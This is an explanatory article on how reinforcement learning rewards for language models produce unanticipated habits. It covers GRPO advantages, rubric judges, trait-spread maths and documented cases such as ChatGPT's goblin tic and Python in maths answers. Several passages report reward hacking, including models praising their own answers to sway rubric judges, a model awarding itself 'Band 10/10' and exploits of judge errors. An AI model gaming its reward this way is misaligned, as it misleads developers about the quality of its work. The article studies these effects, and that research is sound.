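# Unanticipated behaviours in reinforcement learning and how feedback can be adjusted during training

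## How reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output or takes an action, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. They use it to teach models to solve mathematics problems, write working programs, search the web and answer in a helpful tone.

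A scoring rule seldom measures everything its designers care about, so models sometimes learn habits during training that nobody anticipated when writing the rule. Developers can write a better rule and train again, or they can change the feedback during training once they see what the model is doing.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and two responses sampled for the same prompt will usually differ. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. It may be a single paragraph or a long chain of reasoning and web searches that ends in a report.

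Training repeats a cycle. The policy samples several rollouts for the same prompt, and the scoring rule gives each one a reward. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group, then changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The updated policy then generates the next rollouts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training of a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the model produced 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, and all 512 were scored. Over 10,400 steps, it produced about 5.3 million outputs, far more than any team could read. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though it had no human-written solutions to imitate during this training.

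### Where the reward comes from

Developers can rarely directly measure what they want, so they reward a stand-in for it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls this stand-in a proxy reward and distinguishes three types for language models: a rule-based check, a trained reward model, and a language model used as a judge.

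The rule-based check is a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the code submitted for a coding problem against test cases. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, assigns +1 to an answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 to anything else. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a second, equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags. These programs take little compute and are harder to exploit than a learned score, but they only work for tasks with a checkable answer. They examine little besides that answer, so the language, length and tone of the reasoning don't affect the result.

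For open-ended requests, developers can train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses people or another AI system would prefer. The reward model scores each response, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long text. Matching lengths does not protect against biases that DeepSeek had not anticipated.

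A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. A language model, called the judge, scores an output against each criterion separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) set out this approach, using criteria specific to each prompt and a yes-or-no verdict on each one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data for hard-to-verify tasks, and the policy network itself acts as the judge.

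Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write research reports and computed its rubric score like this:

**rubric score = (sum of weight × judge's verdict, over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)**

The judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the prompt asks for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. One criterion requires the survey to name the paper that introduced the technique (weight 3), and another requires a comparison of retrieval methods (weight 2). A third describes a fault, copying passages word for word (weight −1). Criteria like this, which lower the score when the fault is present, are called negative rubrics. A survey that names the paper, partly compares the methods and copies passages scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6. Without the copying, it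 would score 0.8.

The reward is calculated exactly, but from verdicts that can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell to 75.8%. Most of its errors there favoured the policy, with 19.8% of all its verdicts giving credit that the majority refused.

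### From scores to an update

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns rewards into a training signal by comparing rollouts with one another. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the average of the group instead. The result is the group advantage, which tells how much better a rollout scored than the others for the same prompt:

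**group advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

Take four surveys written for the prompt above. Their mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.28.

| Survey | Names the paper (3) | Compares methods (2) | Copies passages (−1) | Rubric score | Group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
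| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.41 |

The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes a rollout more or less probable, and its magnitude determines how strongly. Survey A becomes more probable and D less probable. B and C contribute nothing to the update, even though B contains a fault listed in the rubric. GRPO also clips the change in each rollout's probability, which removes the incentive to move the policy very far on one batch.

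Only differences within the group count. Had survey D named the founding paper too, that criterion would have added the same 0.6 to all four scores and vanished when the algorithm subtracted the mean. If all rollouts in a group receive nearly the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. For the same reason, some apparent differences between scoring formulas disappear. Mahmoud and colleagues credit the policy for each fault it avoids and divide by the sum of all the weights with their minus signs removed, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Applied to the verdicts in the table, their formula gives 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, and exactly the same advantages. (Some variants of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation, and there the scale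 of the score matters again.)

These recipes apply a single advantage to the whole rollout, so the update makes everything in survey A more likely, including phrasing and formatting that no criterion covers.

Many recipes also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of output for which the reward is accurate. But it also limits how much the policy can learn, and some recipes, such as *DAPO*, leave it out.

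### What a fixed specification leaves open

A fixed reward specification is a scoring rule that designers set before training and leave unchanged throughout. It includes the text of the criteria, their weights, the judge and the judge's instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) separates general principles that apply to every prompt from criteria tailored to each one. Both are fixed if nobody revises them during the run.

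An unanticipated behaviour is something the model learns to do regularly that the designers did not foresee when they wrote the reward. Such behaviour can be welcome. For example, DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and proper tags, but the model began to re-examine its own reasoning, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. An artefact is a feature of the output that the task did not require and the designers did not foresee. What a developer can do about it depends on how it relates to the reward.

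Some artefacts are behaviours carried over from earlier training that the reward does not measure. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. DeepSeek attributed this to the base model, which had been trained on text in several languages. Neither the answer check nor the format check measured language mixing. The Python code that Shao and colleagues found in a model's attempts at a survey paper also came from the base model.

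Other artefacts arise when the model does the task and an incidental feature of its response raises the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for playful style favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures without anyone knowing.

Exploits are the clearest form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It traces many cases to assumptions the designers didn't know they were making.

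The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the designers had not noticed that a boat could keep scoring from the same targets indefinitely.

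When a rubric is used for the reward, a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases where the training judge gave credit that all three stronger models refused. In about a third of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements. A better judge makes fewer such errors, but it cannot penalise a fault that the rubric omits. In the same experiments, even with a stronger judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the original policy. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

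A developer can often tell these cases apart by removing the feature and scoring the output again. Translating R1-Zero's Chinese phrases into English doesn't change the result of the answer check. Removing a by-product lowers the score but doesn't make the response worse. A boat that races properly also scores lower, but it does what its designers wanted. The test has limits, because a habit that doesn't affect the score of a finished output may still help the model reach the answer. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward for keeping to one language and performance dropped slightly, so language mixing may have been slightly useful.

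### What can change during training

Designers write a fixed specification after seeing only an early model's outputs, or none at all, and the policy then changes during training. Ackermann and colleagues describe two established ways to keep a proxy reward accurate as this happens. One is to hold the policy near its starting point with a KL penalty. The other is to keep updating the proxy with data from the current policy, which takes more resources. The KL penalty can fail. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which policies trained with a judge that scores without reasoning first showed similar reward hacking at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback on the boat's performance might have stopped it from circling.

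Adaptive feedback changes its criteria, weights or training data during training in response to what the model does. DeepSeek used its language reward to correct a problem between one model and the next, whereas adaptive feedback makes such corrections within a training run. If the reward is a rubric, developers can add a criterion for a fault that has just appeared in the rollouts or drop one that every rollout now meets. They can also change the weights so that a fault is penalised more heavily while it is common. A reward model has no list of criteria to edit, so developers gather new comparisons of the policy's current outputs and train the reward model on those.

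## How training makes unspecified behaviour common

A single training step changes a model's behaviour very little, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A behaviour that scores slightly above average becomes slightly more common at each step, and a simplified model of training shows how these increases add up.

### How fast a trait spreads

A trait, here, is any feature that an output either has or lacks, such as containing Python code or mentioning a goblin. Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that have it. Suppose that the policy stores a separate probability for every possible output, and that training reweights the outputs according to their reward. With a learning rate of 1, each output follows this rule:

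**rate of change of its probability = its probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)**

The outputs with the trait have a combined probability of p and a mean reward of R₁, so p changes at the rate p × (R₁ − average reward). If R₀ is the mean reward of the outputs without the trait, the average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. Subtracting this from R₁ leaves (1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). Write D for the gap R₁ − R₀, and the result is:

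**rate of change of p = p(1 − p)D**

A trait spreads slowly when it is rare, because few outputs have it, and when it is nearly universal, because few outputs lack it. With D = 0.05, a trait gains about 0.1 percentage points per step when 2% of outputs have it and 1.25 points when 50% do.

The log-odds of the trait, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), change at the rate D whatever p is, so they change linearly while D is constant. The log-odds are −3.89 when p is 2% and 0 when p is 50%. If D stays at 0.05 per step, p takes about 78 steps to rise from 2% to 50%.

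| Step | Share of outputs with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 34 | 10% |
| 78 | 50% |
| 122 | 90% |
| 156 | 98% |

Real learning rates differ, so an actual run may not take 78 steps. The effect of D is more useful to know. Halving D doubles the time the trait takes to spread, and a penalty larger than D on the trait reverses the spread.

D compares average scores, so a trait can become more common without raising the score of any output. Suppose half of a policy's surveys are thorough and score 0.8, while the other half score 0.6. Python code appears in 30% of the thorough surveys and 10% of the others, and has no effect on the score. Surveys with code then average 0.75 and those without it about 0.69, so D is about 0.06. Training makes code more common because it makes thorough surveys more common. In the idealised policy, the share of surveys with code rises from 20% to 30% and then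 stops, because every survey is now thorough and D is zero.

The Price equation, used in evolutionary theory, is a more general version of this calculation. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a simulation study of cultural evolution, applies it to the spread of behavioural strategies. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and fitness, or reproductive success. For a trait that outputs either have or lack, the covariance between the trait and reward is exactly p(1 − p)D.

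The same study further divides selection into selection between groups and selection within them. GRPO removes selection between groups by subtracting the mean score for each prompt. If code appeared mostly on easy prompts where every rollout scores well, that alone would not make it more common. For selection to spread code, rollouts with code have to outscore other rollouts for the same prompt.

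### Where real training departs from the equation

The idealised policy can change the probability of one output without affecting the others, except that the total must stay at 100%. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so rewarding playful metaphors in one kind of conversation can change the network's style in another. The equation also averages over every possible output, whereas a real training run uses only the few that it samples. It leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's clipping, both of which slow changes to the policy.

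Even without these complications, how a policy computes its probabilities affects which traits become common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) examines a policy that has one adjustable number per output and converts these numbers into probabilities. Ordinary gradient training changes each number in proportion to the output's probability times its reward minus the average reward. Common outputs therefore get larger changes than rare ones with the same reward.

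Suppose three outputs have shares of 30%, 10% and 60%, and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the first two outputs are each 0.6 above it. In the idealised policy, their shares grow in proportion and the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1. In Geodesic's model, the first output's number rises by 0.18 and the second's by only 0.06, which widens the ratio to about 3.4 to 1 after one step. Geodesic proved that, with exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, the ratio between two outputs tied for the highest reward keeps growing in favour of whichever started out more common. Two ways of doing a task can therefore end up with very different frequencies even though they earn the same reward.

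Two systems can earn the same reward during training and still differ in what they have learned. In another of Geodesic's toy models, two internal motivations produce the same behaviour on training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere, so the training curves look identical whichever motivation is becoming dominant. Geodesic cautions that toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in large language models.

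Unrewarded preferences can also push out correct methods. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how different ways of carrying out a strategy compete during training with automatically checked answers. Training can discourage a correct but specialised approach if it performs worse than its competitors, while reinforcing an easy, general one such as brute computation. The paper's term for this is "expression pruning". A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the loss, because the surviving approach also gives correct answers.

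But training may do more than reweight existing outputs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, trained its coding model by reinforcement learning and measured both its average performance and its best result over several attempts at each problem. If training only concentrated probability on solutions the model already found easily, the average would rise while the best result stayed about the same. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both rising, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model could also reach more correct solutions after training. The same process could presumably introduce habits that were practically absent at the start, and the equation cannot predict those from their initial frequency.

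In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They argue that discussion of why traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would provide a common basis for testing them. They verified the framework empirically on more than one reinforcement learning pipeline. They aim to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause. In the survey example, developers would need to know whether code itself raises the score or only accompanies thoroughness. Changing how the judge treats code would remove the cause only in the first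 case, although a penalty could suppress the code in both.

### Small differences and the standard deviation

The trait equation uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes advantages. When all the rollouts do equally well at the actual task, this division can magnify a small difference in their rewards.

Suppose a model solves a coding problem correctly in all eight of its rollouts. Six score 1.00, and two score 1.01 because of a small bonus for style. The mean is 1.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the two rollouts with the bonus get an advantage of 0.0075 ÷ 0.0043, or about +1.73. The other six get about −0.58. If instead two rollouts solve the problem and score 1, while six fail and score 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are again about +1.73 and −0.58.

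The size of the gap between the two scores cancels out because it multiplies both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation. If a share q of the group gets the higher score, each of those rollouts has an advantage of √((1 − q) ÷ q), whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 1. If only one of eight rollouts earns the bonus, its advantage is +2.65.

The bonus matters much less when a group contains both correct and failed rollouts. If four of the eight rollouts fail and two of the four correct ones earn the bonus, those two get advantages of about 1.01 and the other two correct ones get about 0.99. As the policy improves, more groups consist entirely of correct rollouts, and in those groups the bonus determines the whole update. Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies random errors in the score, but these push in different directions from group to group and partly cancel,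 whereas a judge's slight but consistent preference for one phrasing pushes in the same direction each time.

Cursor dropped the division because it concluded that dividing causes small behavioural differences to be "massively upweighted" when every rollout in a group is equally correct. Composer 2's training could easily produce such differences, since its reward included terms for coding style, communication and length as well as correctness. Without the division, the two stylish rollouts in the example get an advantage of 0.0075, a hundredth of what they would get for being the only two to solve the problem. However, the division also keeps updates comparable when tasks have rewards on different scales, so developers who drop it have to set those scales themselves.

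Cursor also removed GRPO's adjustment for response length because it introduces a length bias. GRPO averages the update over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each response, so it discourages each token in a failed 2,000-token response half as strongly as each token in a failed 1,000-token response. Training can therefore make a model's failures longer even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

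### Rewards that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an agent whose reward covers only some of the attributes that matter to its user. They proved that, under certain assumptions, optimising such a reward can make the outcome arbitrarily bad for the user. One assumption is that each further unit of an attribute is worth less to the user than the one before (decreasing marginal utility). Another is that each further unit takes more away from the other attributes than the one before (increasing opportunity cost).

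An invented example shows how the two combine. A survey has coverage x and readability y, and its value to the user is ln x + ln y. The model's capacity is limited, so x² + y² cannot exceed 50. The reward is ln x, so it counts only coverage.

| State of the policy | Coverage x | Readability y | Reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity runs out | 7 | 1 | 1.946 | 1.946 |
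| Coverage pushed further | 7.071 | 0.01 | 1.956 | −2.649 |
| Best for the user | 5 | 5 | 1.609 | 3.219 |

At first there is spare capacity, so coverage rises without reducing readability, and the user benefits. Once capacity runs out, coverage can rise only if readability falls. The last 0.01 of reward lowers the value to the user by 4.6, more than twice what the user had gained from training up to that point. As y approaches zero, the value to the user falls without limit.

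Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that letting the user update the objective over time can lead to better outcomes. If a developer in the example notices that readability is falling and adds ln y to the reward, training moves towards the last row of the table. This works only if the developer recognises which attribute is missing from the reward and the policy can still recover it.

The collapse in this example happens only when optimisation nears the limit of the model's capacity. A pretrained language model can already write readable prose, and a short run may end while coverage is still improving without making anything else worse. Rubric scores also have a maximum, after which extra coverage does not raise the score, but a reward model's score need not have one. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect prolonged optimisation to cause damage, but it cannot be used to estimate when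 that damage will begin in a particular run.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues considered when a proxy reward is safe to optimise regardless of how training proceeds. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

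Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. If one choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it is never worse for the owner.

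That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing else. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.4, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.4. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over all policies that can act at random, two rewards that rank the policies differently can be unhackable only if one is constant. Language models are policies of this kind, so a reward that omits anything of value is, in principle, hackable.

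In theory, staying close to a pretrained model does not avoid the problem, because the proof also holds within any small region where every action's probability can vary freely. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid it either. But a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot adjust all its probabilities independently, and the policies it can reach may not fill such a region. For any finite set of policies, such as the checkpoints saved during a run, there is at least one nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards, but the developers' reward and their real aims may not form such a pair.

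The definition is also very strict, because a proxy reward counts as hackable if any harmful change would raise it, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their conclusion, and leave open whether a hackable proxy could be safe under limited optimisation. They cite mixed experimental results from Pan and colleagues (2022), who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

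The trait equation helps apply these results to a training run of limited length. If outputs with a trait score higher on the training reward, D is positive and the trait spreads, even if those outputs are worse by the designers' own standard. How soon this matters depends on how common the trait was at the start. A trait found in one output per million has log-odds of −13.8, so with D = 0.05 it reaches 50% of the idealised policy's outputs after about 276 steps. But a real policy can only learn from behaviour it samples. At DeepSeek's rate of 512 outputs per step, such a trait would first appear after about 1,950 steps on average.

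Geodesic modelled this competition between an honest solution and a dishonest one, the hack. The honest solution works on 80% of tasks and earns an average reward of 0.8, while the hack always earns 1. In this model, if both start out equally common, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest solution first, and a run that stops there looks safe. With enough further training, the hack still takes over because it earns more.

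### Different habits from the same starting point

Geodesic's calculations also show that the outcome can depend heavily on chance. When two outputs have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, exact gradients keep them equal. But when Geodesic computed updates from a limited number of sampled outputs, twenty runs from that starting point ended with quite different mixtures of the two. An output that happens to appear more often in the first few samples becomes more probable, so it is more likely to appear in later ones. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the differences between runs but did not eliminate them.

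A small experiment with a real language model produced much stranger variation. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, on rewards that it gave itself. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model's own nature, and others were moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up question asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and GRPO used that number. In 30 runs, the question also stated that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other 30, it only asked what reward the model would give its response. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with 16 rollouts per prompt, for 600 steps.

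All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed humanlike feelings, others professed bliss or love of the universe, and one type was a "Party loyalist". Some wrote meaningless strings of hyphenated words. One exploited its own grading by declaring its answer "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Meta's Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

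Within each set of 30, the question, the starting model and the prompts were the same, so the differences presumably came from random sampling. The set-up made it unusually easy for these small differences to grow. Because the model being trained also assigned the rewards, a change in its habits could change what it rewarded next, and D could shift along with the trait. The model also favoured high marks before training. When Zhong tested the plain grading question on it at that stage, it named a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were nines. Many rollouts would then have had tied or nearly tied rewards, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps when rewards are that close.

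The outcomes also need careful interpretation because many of the trained models that claimed to have feelings answered "yes" to almost any question. Zhong therefore repeated the comparison with those models left out. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. A program that checks answers would keep the reward for correctness stable, which this model's self-assessment could not do. But chance early in training could still determine which of several equally correct styles the policy adopts.

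## Documented cases and how they were traced

The trait equation starts from D, the gap in reward between outputs with a trait and outputs without it. Developers usually have to work backwards from a strange habit to what made it common. In four published cases, the causes were a habit from pretraining, a reward for style, a judge that scored outputs as if their claims were true, and a shift in the balance between several reward signals.

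### Python in mathematics answers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, often answers a problem by writing a Python program. It cannot run the program, so it also writes the output it predicts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that, before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, contained Python.

Researchers tested how little information a reward could carry and still improve a model. Using GRPO, they trained a model that began at 49.4% accuracy on several different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random raised it by 21.4. Even rewarding answers that matched wrong ones raised it by 24.1.

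OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or nothing from the uninformative rewards. The team compared its reasoning with that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that OLMo2-7B wrote no code. They then tracked the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained the word "python" during training. The share reached about 90% within 15 steps under most of the rewards, and rose more slowly under the coin-toss reward but eventually reached 95.6%.

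Other models also wrote code before training, but it did not always go with correct answers:

| Model, before reinforcement learning | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general-purpose) | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

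If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the difference between the last two columns gives a rough estimate of D. It is about +0.33 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B. Consistent with these signs, training on correct answers made code more common in the first model and less common in the second. Code later became less common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the model became more accurate at reasoning in ordinary language. The estimate is rough because a model may choose code for easier problems, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same problem.

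The coin toss gives answers with and without code the same average reward, so D is zero and there must be another explanation. Shao and colleagues pointed to GRPO's clipping, which limits each token's growth in proportion to its current probability, so common choices have more room to grow. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but a token at 5% can rise only to 6%. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably increased code or accuracy, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

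The researchers also tested whether writing code was responsible for the higher accuracy. They made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer by saying it would use Python, which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. In another experiment, they rewarded correctly formatted answers only if those answers contained no Python, and the format reward stopped improving the model. Rewarding wrong answers still raised accuracy on MATH-500 with Python excluded, so training also brought out useful habits other than writing code, possibly including less repetition.

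Later papers disagree about why accuracy rose. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly created calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and random rewards made training unstable.

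Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagreed with both explanations. They derived an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that this effect was too small to act as a learning signal. They also obtained gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot explain. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, and that alone could spread a habit from two-thirds of answers to nearly all of them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

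Even so, the model was already writing Python before training began. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers further evidence that random rewards bring out existing behaviour. Its experiments trained models with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

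### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider the level alarming.

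The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI looked at which conversations contained the words and found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5). A general internet trend would have raised its use more evenly across personalities. The Nerdy personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

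OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word. The figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how much higher the scores were.

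Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the words also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared with and without the instructions during training. The rate without them started much lower, but both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general style.

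Reusing the model's outputs can then make the habit even more common. Developers select some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. If those rollouts mention goblins, the model learns the word as part of a good answer and produces it more often in later rollouts. This raises p in the trait equation before reinforcement learning begins.

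OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it. The habit plausibly returned through the fine-tuning data, though OpenAI doesn't report how much that data contributed.

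### Answers that praise themselves

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes using rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks such as creative writing and emotional conversation. In the first runs, the model quickly learned to raise its reward without giving better answers. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, collected rollouts with abnormally high rewards and sorted them into recurring patterns. The model opened some responses by praising the user's question, and in others it praised its own answer, for example by saying that what followed was well structured and comprehensive.

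Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a response that introduces its own advice as the most relevant, and they note that such self-praise often leads the judge to rate the advice as relevant. A rubric written in advance for a single prompt mostly lists what a good answer should contain, so it is unlikely to include a criterion against self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues cite another team that saw long self-evaluations aimed at a rubric judge and also responded with new criteria.

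Huang and colleagues added a separate check to all later stages of training. A language model picks out the first sentence of the response and decides whether it compliments the question. It then searches the whole text for praise of the response itself. A remark that artificial intelligence is an interesting field passes because it compliments the subject, not the question. Any response that fails the check scores zero, however good the rest of it is.

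The zero reward discourages self-praise only if some rollouts in the group don't contain it. The team reports that the check prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and that they could then train for longer. They don't report how often self-praise occurred before or after adding the check, so we don't know how much the check reduced it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured a similar habit in *OPD Before RL*. They prepared two models for rubric training on science questions. One imitated complete answers by a stronger model that had seen the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the stronger model's predictions for each next token. Both then trained with the rubric as the reward. After 600 steps, the researchers searched the models' responses for phrases that mentioned the rubric or described the response's own correctness, structure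 or length. They found such phrases in 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's.

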